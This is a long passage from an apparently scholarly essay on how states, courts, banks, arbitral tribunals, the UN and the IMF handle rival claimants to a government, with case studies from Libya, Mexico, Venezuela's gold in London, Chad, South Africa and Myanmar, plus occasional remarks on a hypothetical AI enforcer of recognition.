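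Split recognition alone does not explain the war. Fernández-Molina objects to calling it a proxy war, because Libyan leaders sought foreign support and used it for their own ends. Formal recognition was also less divided than the fighting suggests. Russia, Egypt and the Emirates attended a conference in Berlin in January 2020 that endorsed the 2015 agreement as the only workable framework for Libya, but the fighting continued. Haftar obtained weapons despite lacking recognition, but Russia worked through a company, whereas Turkey could cite a signed agreement and a parliamentary vote. This difference fits Westad's point about open and secret aid.

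Different states backed Libya's rival claimants, which kept either side from imposing itself on the whole country but also brought Turkey and Egypt close to fighting each other in the summer of 2020. The Libyan sides agreed to a ceasefire on 23 October 2020. A unity government took office in March 2021, this time with the House's approval, but by March 2022 the House had appointed a rival cabinet and the country again had two governments. A single enforcer could have prevented the standoff between Turkey and Egypt. But it would have had to decide whether the GNA could invite foreign help without the House's consent, and the side it ruled against would have had no other army to call on.

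### When one recognizer mattered most

In the early twentieth century, the United States came close to being the only recognizer in Mexico and Central America, though no state has ever fully held that position. It controlled much of the supply of loans and weapons, and it was willing to send marines. In 1907 the five Central American states agreed not to recognize a government that had come to power by coup or revolution until freely elected representatives had reorganized the country. In 1923 they tightened the rule to deny recognition to a coup leader even after an election. The United States signed neither treaty but used both to guide its own policy.

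In Mexico, the United States backed its disapproval of a new government with arms and troops. General Victoriano Huerta overthrew the elected president, Francisco Madero, in February 1913, and Madero's guards murdered him days later. The American president, Taft, who would later arbitrate the Tinoco case, left office two weeks after the coup without recognizing Huerta. His successor, Woodrow Wilson, refused to recognize Huerta, although Britain and other European powers did. In February 1914 Wilson allowed Huerta's opponents to buy American arms, and in April American forces occupied the port of Veracruz. Huerta resigned in July, after rebel armies had defeated his forces in the north.

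The victors then fought one another. In October 1915 Wilson recognized Venustiano Carranza's faction and cut off arms to its rival, Pancho Villa. He also let Carranza's troops travel by rail through the United States to reinforce the border town of Agua Prieta, where they beat Villa in November. The following March, Villa's men raided Columbus, New Mexico, and Wilson sent an army into Mexico after them.

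Washington also used recognition to bargain. Peterson observes in *The Main Criteria for Recognition* that governments are free to trade recognition for concessions when they have no agreed rule for granting it. The United States withheld recognition from President Álvaro Obregón from 1920 until August 1923, after talks had produced an understanding on American oil and land interests. Part of Obregón's army rebelled that December, and the United States sold him weapons.

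The cause of Federico Tinoco's fall in Costa Rica is less clear. Wilson refused to recognize him throughout his rule, which made it difficult for him to borrow abroad. But in Tinoco's last months, protests broke out in the capital and armed exiles invaded from Nicaragua, so Wilson's refusal may have weakened him without deciding the outcome.

General Maximiliano Hernández Martínez outlasted the same policy. He became president of El Salvador after a coup in December 1931, and the treaty of 1923 disqualified him. Within weeks his army crushed a peasant uprising and killed thousands of people. The United States withheld recognition for two years but did not arm a rival or send troops to remove him. It recognized him in January 1934, after El Salvador and Costa Rica renounced the treaty, and he stayed in power until 1944.

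These cases are too few to isolate the effect of non-recognition, and each government that fell also had armed enemies. Still, the contrast between Huerta and Martínez suggests that refusing recognition had the most effect when the United States backed it with force. British recognition helped Huerta little once Wilson was arming his opponents. An AI enforcer would always have force available, so its refusals would be closer to Wilson's treatment of Huerta than to the two years of non-recognition that Martínez waited out. Mexico's factions also had to satisfy a foreign president whom no Mexican had elected and whose reasons ranged from disgust at a murder to the interests of oil companies.

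### Fighting for the capital

Foreign recognition can influence where rebels fight as well as who helps them. Landau-Wells studied the 61 civil wars that began between 1945 and 2014 in which rebels tried to take over the whole state. She left out wars of secession, coups and popular revolutions. For each war, she used documents, histories and press reports to reconstruct when foreign states and the UN accepted a new government and what the rebels controlled at the time.

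She compared two explanations for when states recognize rebels. If states act out of self-interest, they should recognize useful rebels early, especially where there is oil or other wealth to gain. If they follow a simple rule instead, recognition should come when rebels take the capital, whatever else they hold.

The wars produced 18 unconstitutional transfers of authority. In 16 of them, at least one state recognized the rebels before they had won militarily, and the median war went on for another 6.8 years. These governments usually held the capital but seldom had effective control of the whole country. The remaining 56 wars contained 11 early recognitions, and in nine of those the rebels held the capital. The median gap between taking the city and gaining an ally's recognition was two days. Economic gain explained much less. In 14 of those 56 wars, rebels with foreign allies had gained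 some control over natural resources, but the allies recognized them early in only two, both times after the capital had fallen. Landau-Wells examined Angola, Cambodia and Chad in detail and used Libya in 2011 as an opening example.

Chad is the clearest example. In June 1982 Hissène Habré's forces took the capital, N'Djamena, though they never controlled the country. Nigeria and Guinea recognized him within days, the United States followed that month, and Habré's delegate took Chad's UN seat in October without incident. In 1990 Idriss Déby's forces crossed 600 miles in two days to take N'Djamena from Habré, and France was dealing with Déby as head of state within days. In 1971, by contrast, Libya's Muammar Qaddafi had recognized a Chadian rebel group confined to one border region. No other state joined him, and he withdrew the recognition by 1972.

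In June 1975, as three movements fought over Angola, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger told President Ford that "whoever has the capital has a claim on international support." By November the Soviet-backed MPLA held the capital, Luanda, and Kissinger was telling American embassies to argue that the movement controlled only a minority of the territory and people. A dozen states recognized the MPLA within two days of independence, but none recognized the rival coalition, not even the states arming it. The United States vetoed Angola's admission to the UN in June 1976 and dropped its opposition six months later. It withheld its own recognition until 1993, and the war continued until 2002.

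Landau-Wells argues that this habit gives armed groups a reason to take the capital whatever the losses, and no reason to keep it intact. In 12 of the 18 or 19 wars in which rebels contested the capital (the article gives both totals), the city suffered heavy destruction, mass displacement or both. Two battles for N'Djamena in 1979 and 1980 destroyed most of the city's physical infrastructure and drove about 100,000 of its 200,000 people into Cameroon. Charles Taylor already dominated most of Liberia but was set on taking Monrovia because he saw it as the way to become the country's internationally recognized president.

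The evidence that states reward control of the capital is stronger than the evidence that this is why rebels attack it. A capital holds the ministries, the army's headquarters and the president, so rebels would have reason to want it even if it didn't bring foreign recognition. Landau-Wells accepts that capitals have symbolic value at home, and she did not test whether the low bar for recognition encourages people to start wars. Her measure of destruction is also fairly broad, since it includes any city that saw substantial use of heavy artillery.

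Later research on rebel strategy offers explanations for why rebels go to the capital that do not depend on recognition. Reeder and Uzonyi (2025), in *Hit where it hurts*, studied which cities rebels attacked between 2000 and 2020. Strong groups tended to head straight for the capital, moderately strong ones zigzagged toward it, and the weakest circled in their own areas. The more valuable a group found the other cities within its reach, the less likely it was to move on the capital. Uzonyi (2025), in *Capitals Under Siege*, found that reaching the capital is often not enough to win. Of four ways of fighting there, only a siege consistently raised the chance of victory. If recognition does draw rebels to the capital, it endangers the people living there, because besiegers often cut off water and power, as Taylor's forces did in Monrovia.

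The capital rule may also be weakening. Even in Landau-Wells's data, the Taliban took Kabul in 1996 but won recognition from only three states and never got Afghanistan's UN seat. Before the GNA existed, most foreign states recognized the government in eastern Libya while its rivals held Tripoli. The Houthis hold Sana'a but have gained very little recognition. These cases fit Pavlopoulos's view that a constitutional claim now outweighs control.

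Landau-Wells wants states to change the incentive together. They would stop treating control of territory, however much, as enough for recognition, and the UN would be willing to leave a country's seat empty, so every armed group could be denied recognition. States could then disqualify leaders whose forces targeted civilians or carried out ethnic cleansing. She rejects simply requiring more territory, because fighters would do whatever damage it took to meet the new requirement.

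Her argument about incentives is stronger for a single enforcer. Rebels who take a capital today can't be sure how many states will recognize them, or how soon. An enforcer that published its test and always acted on it would remove that doubt, and claimants would know what to seize. A constitutional test would only move the contest to the bodies that certify who legally holds office. Gbagbo already had a friendly Constitutional Council in Côte d'Ivoire, when the prize was much smaller than the backing of an enforcer that no army could resist.

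## When one court or bank has to choose

The Bank of England holds about 31 tonnes of gold for the Central Bank of Venezuela. In 2019 Venezuela's rival presidents each had a board that claimed to run that central bank, and the two boards gave conflicting orders about the gold. If the Bank of England delivered the gold to one board and a court later ruled for the other, it might have to pay for the same gold twice.

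### Two boards and one customer

Nicolás Maduro named a new head of the central bank in June 2018, and the opposition-led National Assembly declared the appointment unconstitutional. In July 2019 Juan Guaidó, acting as interim president, appointed an ad hoc board to manage the bank's reserves abroad. A week later Venezuela's Supreme Tribunal declared the board's appointment void.

Deutsche Bank went to court first. It owed the central bank about $120 million under a gold swap, a contract that exchanges gold for cash, and had received conflicting instructions about where to pay. In May 2019 it asked the English High Court to appoint receivers, who hold disputed property until a court decides who may have it. Deutsche Bank paid the money to the receivers, so it no longer had to choose which instructions to follow.

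A year later Maduro's board sued the Bank of England for refusing its instructions and asked for an urgent hearing because of the pandemic. The Bank responded within five days with a stakeholder application, which asks a court whose orders the holder of someone else's property should follow, according to the UK Supreme Court's *“Maduro Board” of the Central Bank of Venezuela v “Guaidó Board”* (2021).

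The High Court judge in the Deutsche Bank case had already written to the foreign secretary in February 2020, asking whom Britain recognized as Venezuela's head of state and whom as its head of government. The Foreign Office replied by quoting a February 2019 statement in which Jeremy Hunt, then foreign secretary, had recognized Guaidó as "constitutional interim President" until credible elections could take place. The reply did not address the two positions separately.

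### The one voice rule

English courts follow the government on such questions under the "one voice" principle. Lord Atkin said in 1939 that "our state cannot speak with two voices on such a matter." The idea is much older. One of the early cases, from 1804, was also a suit against the Bank of England, and it followed a revolution in Switzerland.

Under this principle, a court asks whom the British government recognizes and doesn't investigate who governs Venezuela. Lord Lloyd-Jones, who wrote the Supreme Court's judgment, reasoned that the government decides whom to recognize, so only the government can tell a court what it has decided. Taft had treated recognition only as evidence, but an English court has to accept its own government's statement as conclusive, whatever the reasons behind it.

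The principle works only if ministers have made a statement, and since 1980 Britain has usually declined to recognize governments at all. In a case about the proceeds of a cargo of rice bought for Somalia, Mr Justice Hobhouse asked whether the group claiming the money existed as a government, rather than guess at recognition from Britain's diplomatic dealings. He found that the group did not.

Britain had issued a statement on Venezuela, but the courts disagreed about what it meant. Britain had kept its ambassador in Caracas, continued to accept Maduro's ambassador in London, and refused diplomatic status to Guaidó's envoy. Maduro's board argued that Britain therefore still accepted Maduro as the man actually exercising the president's powers. It relied on two cases from the 1930s, about banks in Ethiopia and Spain, in which English judges had given effect to the acts of the authority in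 control although Britain also recognized a rival. The High Court ruled for Guaidó's board in July 2020. The Court of Appeal reversed that ruling in October, holding that Britain might recognize Guaidó as entitled to the office and Maduro as its actual holder, and it wanted the Foreign Office to clarify.

On 20 December 2021 the Supreme Court unanimously held that no clarification was needed. By recognizing Guaidó as president, Britain had necessarily refused to recognize Maduro as president for any purpose, and its continuing dealings with Maduro's diplomats did not change that. The judgment gave the lower courts a clear answer. It also gave Guaidó a status that British diplomats had carefully avoided giving him in their daily business.

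English courts generally don't challenge a foreign government's official acts within its own territory, and that rule protected Guaidó's appointments. But the rule does not cover the decisions of foreign courts, and Venezuela's Supreme Tribunal had declared the appointments void. The UK Supreme Court sent the case back to the High Court to decide whether to give effect to the Tribunal's rulings. It said English judges could not give effect to any ruling whose reasoning depended on Guaidó not being president, because that would contradict the British government's recognition of him.

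The restriction left Maduro's board with few arguments. The High Court rejected the Venezuelan rulings in 2022, and the Court of Appeal upheld that decision in 2023 (Deka Chambers, *Should the judgments of the Venezuelan Supreme Tribunal of Justice be recognised*, 2023).

This is an odd outcome for a decision based on a constitutional claim. A British minister had defended the recognition of Guaidó partly by arguing that he and the Assembly had acted consistently with Venezuela's constitution. Venezuela's highest constitutional court disagreed, but in London the minister's reading prevailed. Guaidó's board alleged that the Venezuelan judges were corrupt and served Maduro. If so, following their rulings would have let Maduro's allies certify him, much as Gbagbo's allies on the Constitutional Council certified Gbagbo in Côte d'Ivoire. But the 2021 ruling didn't depend on that allegation, and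 it would have restricted an honest Venezuelan court in the same way.

### Agreement in Caracas, and gold still in London

Guaidó's board won in court but did not get the gold, which was still in the Bank's vaults when American forces seized Maduro in January 2026.

In August 2026, after two weeks of US-brokered talks, Delcy Rodríguez's government and the opposition agreed to seek the gold together, according to Euronews' *Venezuela seeks return of 31 tonnes of gold worth €4bn* (2026). Rodríguez wanted to spend it on areas damaged by two earthquakes on 24 June, according to Venezuelan state radio in De La Cruz's *President Delcy Rodríguez reiterates efforts to recover Venezuelan gold retained in England* (2026). By early December, her government and representatives of the Assembly elected in 2015 had agreed that the central bank's board in Caracas was the "only legitimate authority" over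 the gold, and said the English court had formal notice of this, according to Europa Press' *Gobierno y oposición pactan que el Banco Central de Venezuela disponga del* (2026).

The Bank still did not release the gold. When Chris Elmore, the British minister for Latin America, visited Caracas that month, the British embassy repeated that the Bank could not act without a new court order establishing who had authority over the reserves (MercoPress, *Venezuela presses London over gold held at the Bank of England*, 2026). Elmore called the gold a legal matter (La República, *Ministro británico afirma que el oro de Venezuela depositado en el Banco*, 2026). The Foreign Office had said in September that it was not a party to the case and that the courts were independent.

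The Bank is waiting for the courts, the courts follow ministers on who is president, and ministers say the gold is a matter for the courts to decide. The agreement may resolve this deadlock, because a judge might be able to approve a settlement between the two boards without deciding who governs Venezuela.

The gold was worth about $1.95 billion when the Supreme Court gave its judgment and about $4 billion in September 2026, so the delay has not reduced its value. But Venezuela could not spend the money during the pandemic or in the months after the earthquakes.

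The Financial Times reported in September that the two sides were also discussing moving the gold to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Venezuela seeks to transfer disputed UK gold reserves to New York*. Rodríguez's government would gain legal control of the gold and could borrow against it, but could not sell it immediately. Any future dispute over the gold would then fall under an American rule that gives the decision to the secretary of state.

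### The American certificate

Section 25B of the Federal Reserve Act, the 1941 law behind Pompeo's certification of Guaidó, sets out a procedure for deciding who may sign for a foreign account. It covers property that a Federal Reserve bank or an insured commercial bank holds for a foreign state or its central bank, provided that the United States recognizes the state. The procedure has three steps:

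1. The foreign state's accredited representative in the United States tells the secretary of state who has authority over the property.
2. The secretary accepts that person's authority and certifies it to the bank.
3. If the bank then pays on that person's orders, the law conclusively presumes the payment lawful and frees the bank from any further liability for the money.

The secretary controls the first two steps, since he decides which envoy counts as the accredited representative and then whether to accept the person the envoy names. A claimant whom the United States doesn't recognize has no part in the procedure.

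Recognition can quickly determine who controls a government's money, as it did in Panama. In February 1988 President Eric Arturo Delvalle tried to dismiss General Manuel Noriega, who commanded the armed forces, and the legislature removed Delvalle instead. The United States continued to recognize Delvalle, and the State Department certified his ambassador's authority over Panama's accounts. Within weeks a federal court in New York had barred several banks from paying Noriega's government. Panama uses the dollar, so its banks soon ran short of cash and closed for weeks. Losing the accounts hurt Noriega's government and the public, but it did not return Delvalle to office, and Noriega held power until the American invasion of December 1989.

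Both systems give a bank similar protection, but New York's does so much faster. In London, both boards at least had lawyers and a right of appeal. That advantage is smaller than it looks, because they argued mostly about what a British minister's statement meant. Neither system requires a judge to find out who governs the foreign country before the money moves.

### Arbitrators without a foreign ministry

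Investment tribunals are panels of arbitrators that hear claims by foreign companies against states, usually under a treaty. They have no government of their own to follow. In several cases against Venezuela, Maduro and Guaidó each sent lawyers to defend the country. EJIL: Talk!'s *Contested Governments and State Representation before International Courts and Tribunals* compares how the arbitrators dealt with the rival teams.

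Some tribunals avoided choosing between rival legal teams. The American oil company ConocoPhillips had won more than $8 billion from Venezuela for expropriated oil projects. In August 2019, while considering corrections to its award, the tribunal let two teams speak for Venezuela because their positions didn't conflict. In April 2020, the committee hearing Venezuela's request to annul the award kept the representation already in place. It thought two teams could be workable if ConocoPhillips agreed to answer both, and both wanted the same result.

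This approach fails when the two teams disagree about what their state wants. At least two tribunals have said that a case cannot proceed if a state's representatives contradict each other. For example, one team might accept a settlement offer that the other rejects.

In the case of Valores Mundiales, whose subsidiaries milled flour in Venezuela, the committee instead made the newcomer prove its claim. The lawyers already acting for Venezuela could stay unless the rival lawyers proved that they represented its government. If the rivals failed, the committee never had to examine the government behind the existing lawyers. This method keeps a case moving, but it favors whichever government hired the lawyers before the dispute began, usually the one that already held the ministries.

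Some arbitrators did not count the states that recognized each president because they regarded the identity of a government as a political question that they had no power to decide. The tribunal in *Mobil Cerro Negro v. Venezuela* (2021) added that it was choosing a representative only to keep the proceedings fair and orderly, and that this could require different criteria from those used to recognize a government. It did not rule out following another body's decision on who represented Venezuela, but found none at the relevant institutional level.

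Counting recognitions would also have raised practical problems. Some recognitions of Guaidó, such as Germany's, were only political, so arbitrators would first have had to decide what each state's statement meant. They would then have had to decide how many recognitions were enough, the question Pavlopoulos raised about the constitutive view.

A post on EJIL: Talk! argues that arbitrators are too reluctant to decide which claimant is the government under international law. Each state has only one government, which normally represents it, so identifying that government would settle any case in principle and make different tribunals more likely to agree. The prosecutor's office of the International Criminal Court did this in 2014, when it concluded that Mohamed Morsi's camp was no longer the government of Egypt. Recognition by other states can still serve as evidence. The proposal's weakness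 is that lawyers disagree about the test. The post accepts that a tribunal may fall back on the existing representation, or wait, when the law is too unclear to apply.

The International Court of Justice has waited out one dispute over who governed a country and accepted one side's agent in another. In 2009 the authorities who had removed Manuel Zelaya brought a case against Brazil in the name of Honduras, and Zelaya's foreign minister denied that they could do so. The Court took no action until the dispute over the government was resolved. Waiting was harder in 2021, because Myanmar was already defending a genocide case brought by The Gambia when the army seized power. Both the junta and the ousted civilian government claimed to speak for the country. Myanmar's embassy in Brussels, which had handled the earlier appointment of the country's agent, followed the junta's orders, and the Court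 accepted the agent the junta had chosen.

Arbitrators can get these choices wrong, and annulment may be the only way to correct the mistake. Under the World Bank's arbitration convention, a separate committee can annul an award if the tribunal seriously departed from a fundamental rule of procedure. A government that the arbitrators wrongly shut out could argue that its state never received a hearing.

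A Libyan case shows why such a route matters. In 2016 the justice minister of the eastern government signed a settlement with Sorelec, a French construction company. Arbitrators sitting in Paris endorsed it, so Libya owed €230 million, or €452 million if it missed the deadline. Libya challenged the awards, and in 2020 the Paris Court of Appeal annulled them after finding strong signs of corruption behind the settlement. The court relied on the corruption, not on the minister's lack of authority, but without its ruling the whole country would have owed the money under a settlement signed by one faction.

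### Choosing, deferring, freezing and waiting for agreement

An institution that chooses between the claimants itself helps the winner and everyone else who needs the matter settled. It also takes the blame if it chooses wrongly, which is one reason banks avoid choosing. Hobhouse could decide the Somali case on the facts because a judge faces little personal risk and the loser can appeal.

A court or bank that defers to someone else protects itself and gives power to whoever makes the decision. In London and New York the foreign ministry decided, so the claimant with support there had the advantage. Deferring also lets one decision settle many cases. Guaidó did not have to persuade each English judge that he was president, because Hunt's statement bound them all.

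Which side a freeze helps depends on what is frozen. The government that controls a country would usually be the one spending its money, so a frozen account hurts that government and helps its challenger. Maduro lost the use of the gold for years, although Guaidó never got it. When an institution puts off deciding who may speak for a country, the existing representative usually stays in place, so the delay helps the incumbent.

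The last option is to require both claimants to agree, which gives each a veto. This helps the weaker side most. The representatives of the 2015 Assembly don't govern Venezuela, but Rodríguez's government needed their cooperation over the gold. Requiring agreement can also produce results before anyone settles who is in charge. Libya's sovereign wealth fund had two rival chairmen in 2015, when it was suing Goldman Sachs and Société Générale in London. Both sides supported appointing a receiver to run the lawsuits. Goldman Sachs won its case, but Société Générale settled in 2017 for €963 million, three years before the English courts decided who chaired the fund.

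An institution that insists on agreement between rival claimants must still decide whose consent is necessary. Europa Press describes the Venezuelan agreement as one between the government and "a sector of the opposition," and any group left out of the talks has no veto.

An AI enforcer could use any of these methods for money or gold, which will still be there after a long delay. It would have fewer options with troops at a border, where waiting also favors one side. If the dispute were over who controls the enforcer itself, it could not simply defer to its controller, as English judges defer to ministers. It would need to ask another body whose authority it already accepted. Mistakes would also be harder to correct. A court in Paris could annul the Sorelec awards, but no ruling could bring back people killed in an intervention the enforcer had wrongly allowed.

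## How the United Nations reaches, or avoids, one answer for all

An institution that does not want to choose between two governments can go by which one the United Nations has seated. The prosecutor of the International Criminal Court did this in 2014 by deferring to the UN General Assembly on who could accept the court's jurisdiction for Egypt. But no UN body is responsible for deciding who governs a country. The General Assembly, where 193 states have one vote each, has only a yearly check of delegates' credentials, which *Representation of Member States at the United Nations* (Amirfar, Zamour and Pickard, 2022) calls "curiously ministerial."

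### From a letter to a seat

Credentials are the documents that show a delegate was appointed by a state's government. The Assembly handles them in five steps:

1. Before each yearly session, every member sends the Secretary-General its delegates' names and credentials. Rule 27 of the United Nations' *Rules of Procedure* requires the signature of the head of state, the head of government or the foreign minister. Many governments are late. In 2021 only 86 had sent formal credentials by the time of the check, and another 105 had sent a copy or a letter, according to the UN General Assembly's *Report of the Credentials Committee* (2021).
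2. The Assembly appoints a Credentials Committee of nine states, which its president proposes. On 8 September 2026 the president read out nine names, heard no objection and moved on, as a transcript from the United Nations (2026) shows. By custom China, Russia and the United States always have places, but they have no veto there.
3. The committee usually meets once, in November or December, behind closed doors. Delegates whose own credentials are in dispute can't attend. The committee may recommend accepting credentials, rejecting them or putting off the decision, and it almost never gives reasons.
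4. The Assembly votes on the committee's report or, more often, approves it without a vote.
5. Until then, under Rule 29, a delegate to whom another member has objected sits provisionally, with the same rights as everyone else.

The credentials check is weaker than it looks because it comes so late. In the UN's first years the Credentials Committee met twice a session, but in the 1950s it began meeting only at the end. According to Jhabvala (1977), in *The Credentials Approach to Representation Questions in the U.N. General Assembly*, this never left time to do anything with the committee's report except adopt it.

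Rule 29 also doesn't settle which of two rival delegates should sit, because it covers only the case of one delegate and an objector. In practice, the delegate already seated usually stays. This habit is older than the UN. In 1936, after Italy had conquered Ethiopia, a committee of the League of Nations doubted whether Emperor Haile Selassie still governed enough of the country to appoint delegates. It considered asking the international court in The Hague, decided that an answer would come too late, and let his delegates sit for that session.

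A state can vote to seat a government's delegates at the UN without recognizing that government. Ahlborn (2025), in *Between Idealism and Pragmatism*, explains that a state voting to accept credentials takes part in a collective act of the organization and does not commit itself to relations with the government. Britain once voted to accept the credentials of China's Nationalist delegates while recognizing the Communist government in Beijing, reasoning that the documents themselves were in order.

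### The criteria that the Assembly would not adopt

In 1950, when two governments claimed to represent China, India pointed out that no UN rule covered such a dispute. In a memorandum that March, the UN's lawyers rejected counting how many states recognized each side. They looked instead to Article 4 of the UN Charter, which admits new members only if they are able and willing to carry out the Charter's obligations. They reasoned that only a government with real power could do that, so the UN should ask who exercised effective authority in the territory and whom most of the population habitually obeyed.

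An Assembly committee then drafted a longer list of criteria: control of the territory, acceptance by the population, willingness to meet the obligations of membership, and a rise to power through the country's internal processes. The list included both effective control and something like a constitutional claim, but it did not say how to treat a claimant who had only one of them. The committee could not agree on the list. Egypt proposed replacing it with a sentence under which the Assembly would judge each dispute by its own circumstances and by the Charter's purposes and principles. The Assembly adopted Egypt's version on 14 December 1950 as Resolution 396 (V). Although this left the Assembly without a test to apply, the resolution also recommended that other UN bodies take the Assembly's "attitude" into account.

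The Assembly's later choices don't fit any single test. It accepted the governments that held the territory in Yemen in 1962 and Cambodia in 1973, but it accepted elected governments in exile from Haiti in 1992 and Sierra Leone in 1997. In 1997 it left Cambodia's seat empty. After the Taliban took Kabul in 1996, the committee deferred its decision four years in a row, which left Afghanistan's seat with the delegate of the exiled president, Burhanuddin Rabbani.

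Libya shows that the Assembly can decide quickly when most members want it to. In September 2011, about seven months after Libyan rebels formed their National Transitional Council, the committee recommended seating the council's delegates. Angola, speaking for southern African states, moved to defer the question, but the Assembly rejected the motion by 107 votes to 22, with 12 abstentions, according to a United Nations press release.

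Amirfar and colleagues infer that the committee starts from the previous session's delegates and also weighs control, democratic legitimacy and human rights. Their inference is plausible, but nearly any outcome would fit it, and the committee publishes no records that could show which factor mattered.

### South Africa's credentials

South Africa had no rival government, but many members objected to apartheid and wanted its delegation out. Under Articles 5 and 6 of the Charter, however, the Assembly can suspend or expel a member only if the Security Council recommends it, and any of the Council's five permanent members can veto the recommendation.

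Opponents of apartheid turned to the credentials procedure instead. In 1970 the UN's Legal Counsel advised against this, writing that when nobody else claims to represent a state, rejecting its credentials takes away the rights of membership "in a manner not foreseen by the Charter." The Assembly's president that year, the Norwegian jurist Edvard Hambro, found a compromise. The Assembly declined to accept South Africa's credentials, but he treated this as a solemn condemnation and the delegation kept its seat. The Assembly did the same in each of the next three years.

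In 1974 the compromise broke down. The committee voted 5 to 3, with one abstention, to reject South Africa's credentials. On 30 September the Assembly agreed, by 93 votes to 23 with 14 abstentions, according to Ahlborn. The Assembly also asked the Security Council to review the country's relationship with the UN. In October Britain, France and the United States vetoed expulsion. On 12 November the Assembly's president, Abdelaziz Bouteflika of Algeria, ruled that the repeated rejections amounted to refusing to let the delegation take part. The United States challenged his ruling, and the Assembly upheld it by 91 votes to 22, with 19 abstentions.

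The ruling formally applied only to the Assembly and only to that session, because the Assembly examines credentials afresh each session. But South Africa did not take part in the Assembly's regular work again until apartheid ended in 1994. Jhabvala argues that the Assembly's rules sometimes allow it to exclude delegates without suspending the state. The Legal Counsel's argument is more convincing, because excluding all of a state's delegates takes away its membership rights, whatever the Assembly calls the measure.

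Ahlborn notes more recent suggestions that the Assembly reject the credentials of Russia and Israel over grave violations of the UN's basic rules. Neither country has a rival government claiming the seat, so these rejections too would be penalties rather than choices between claimants.

### Myanmar's two voices

Myanmar's army overthrew the elected civilian government in February 2021. In April a committee of elected members of parliament announced a National Unity Government to oppose the army. The country's ambassador to the UN, Kyaw Moe Tun, sided with the civilians and kept his seat.

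That August the UN received two letters naming different delegates, the first from the army-controlled foreign ministry and the second from Kyaw Moe Tun himself. The army's letter was formally the more regular, since the other came from the man whose authority was in dispute. The committee met on 1 December 2021. Its Swedish chair proposed deferring the decisions on Myanmar and Afghanistan, and nobody asked for a vote. In Afghanistan's case, the Taliban and the fallen republic had also sent rival names. The committee then accepted the credentials of the other 191 members, and the Assembly approved the committee's report six days later.

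The same thing has happened every year since. In 2022 the committee also put off a decision on Libya, where the House of Representatives had appointed a rival cabinet, according to that year's United Nations report. In 2024 it postponed decisions on Myanmar and Afghanistan to "a future time" in the same session, according to the UN General Assembly's *Report of the Credentials Committee* (2024). But the dispute over Myanmar was still open in 2025, when the committee deferred again and the Assembly approved its report by consensus on 12 December, according to a National Unity Government statement in Mizzima's *UN General Assembly keeps Ambassador Kyaw Moe Tun as Myanmar’s UN representative* (2025).

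In September 2026 the military-backed government announced that it had revoked Kyaw Moe Tun's status and called his hold on the office illegitimate, according to The Jakarta Post's *Myanmar says UN envoy illegitimate ahead of credentials decision* (2026). It wanted to replace him with Aung Thurein, a former colonel. On 2 December the committee again deferred its decision, according to DVB's *Ambassador Kyaw Moe Tun retains Myanmar’s seat at the United Nations* (2026).

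A statement from 191 civil society groups, in Burma Campaign UK's *UNGA Keeps Ambassador Kyaw Moe Tun* (2026), welcomed a decision by the Assembly to "retain the credentials" of the ambassador and called it a public rejection of the army's leader, Min Aung Hlaing. The UN's reports from earlier years support a more modest reading. In 2021 and 2024, the resolution accepting other countries' credentials left Myanmar out. Kyaw Moe Tun keeps the seat because the committee has not replaced him. China and Russia, which sit on the committee and have backed the army, could accept that without endorsing him.

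The seat lets him vote and speak at UN meetings, where he made 76 statements during the session that began in 2024. The seat does not give the National Unity Government control over the army, whose air strikes killed at least 100 people in the two weeks after 19 November 2026, according to DVB's count.

Without an answer from the Assembly, other UN bodies had to decide for themselves who could speak for Myanmar. In March 2021 the Human Rights Council, which the Assembly created, let a representative of the junta speak. In April a UN commission for Asia and the Pacific heard a junta deputy minister, while Kyaw Moe Tun was speaking for Myanmar in New York. Barber (2022), in *The Role of the General Assembly in Determining the Legitimacy of Governments*, calls this an "unfortunate scenario."

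Several agencies then chose to leave Myanmar's seat empty. The UN's food agency did so in June 2021 while it waited for guidance from the Credentials Committee, according to a document from the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency. The IAEA did the same that September. At the International Labour Organization, which also seats employers and workers, the empty places excluded Myanmar's employers and trade unionists as well as its officials. In 2024 the organization's own credentials committee expressed regret at the ambiguity and warned that it might have to decide for itself.

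Unlike the Assembly, the International Court of Justice accepted the junta's agent, in The Gambia's genocide case. In February 2022 the National Unity Government had tried to appoint its own agent and to withdraw Myanmar's preliminary objections, the arguments that the Court should not hear the case. The Court instead heard those objections from a junta minister. Amirfar and colleagues, whose law firm had advised a member of the National Unity Government, say this was the first time different governments had represented one state before the Assembly and the Court during the same session. The Court's president remarked that the parties to a case are states, not particular governments.

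The choice of agent probably made little difference at that stage, because the Court rejected the objections in July 2022. On 19 November 2026 it ruled that Myanmar had committed genocide in 2016 and 2017 against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. The judgment binds Myanmar regardless of who governs it.

The UN General Assembly and the International Court of Justice ended up with different claimants representing Myanmar, partly because two ambassadors made different choices. Kyaw Moe Tun, the ambassador in New York, opposed the coup, while the ambassador in Brussels sided with the army. Each institution continued to work with the diplomatic mission it already dealt with. If the ambassadors' loyalties had been reversed, the same habit might well have given the army the Assembly seat and let the civilians represent Myanmar in the genocide case.

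### How the IMF follows its members

The International Monetary Fund counts its members' recognitions, weighted by their votes, which is roughly what the UN's lawyers advised against in 1950. The United States alone has about a sixth of those votes.

The IMF paused its dealings with Venezuela for seven years, until 2026. In March 2020 Nicolás Maduro asked for $5 billion to deal with the pandemic, and the IMF refused because its members did not agree on who governed the country. In August 2021 the IMF issued new reserves to all its members, but neither claimant could use Venezuela's share. That share made up most of the reserves Venezuela held at the IMF when dealings resumed.

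The UN has nearly the same members as the IMF, but it kept seating Maduro's delegates throughout. In 2021, only the United States dissociated itself from accepting them in the Credentials Committee. The two bodies weight votes differently, which explains part of the difference in outcome. The rest comes from the default, since the sitting delegate stays if the Assembly fails to decide, while nobody gets the money if the IMF's members fail to agree.

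### Should one body decide for everyone?

Cole and colleagues want to expand the credentials procedure so that the Credentials Committee, acting through the Assembly, would determine a country's government for every matter that directly involves international law. Their case is strongest when states disagree about who governs. In 2020, Turkey and Egypt could each point to an invitation from a different Libyan body. Under a binding determination, at least one of those invitations would have had no legal force, and everyone would have known which before the troops set out.

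Barrera-Rojas first objects that, under the Charter, the Assembly can only make recommendations to states on most subjects. Changing that would require an amendment, which needs the consent of all five permanent members of the Security Council. Jhabvala thought in 1977 that they were unlikely to agree on one for disputes of this kind.

Barrera-Rojas argues more broadly that recognizers have good reason to disagree, because legitimacy has no single criterion. A court deciding on immunity or on a claimant's power to make treaties needs to consider the context, he says, and a binding decision from a political body would prevent that. Some arbitrators in the Venezuelan cases reasoned similarly, saying that choosing a state's lawyers might call for different criteria from recognizing its government. Barrera-Rojas also warns that a test of effective control rewards people who seize power by force.

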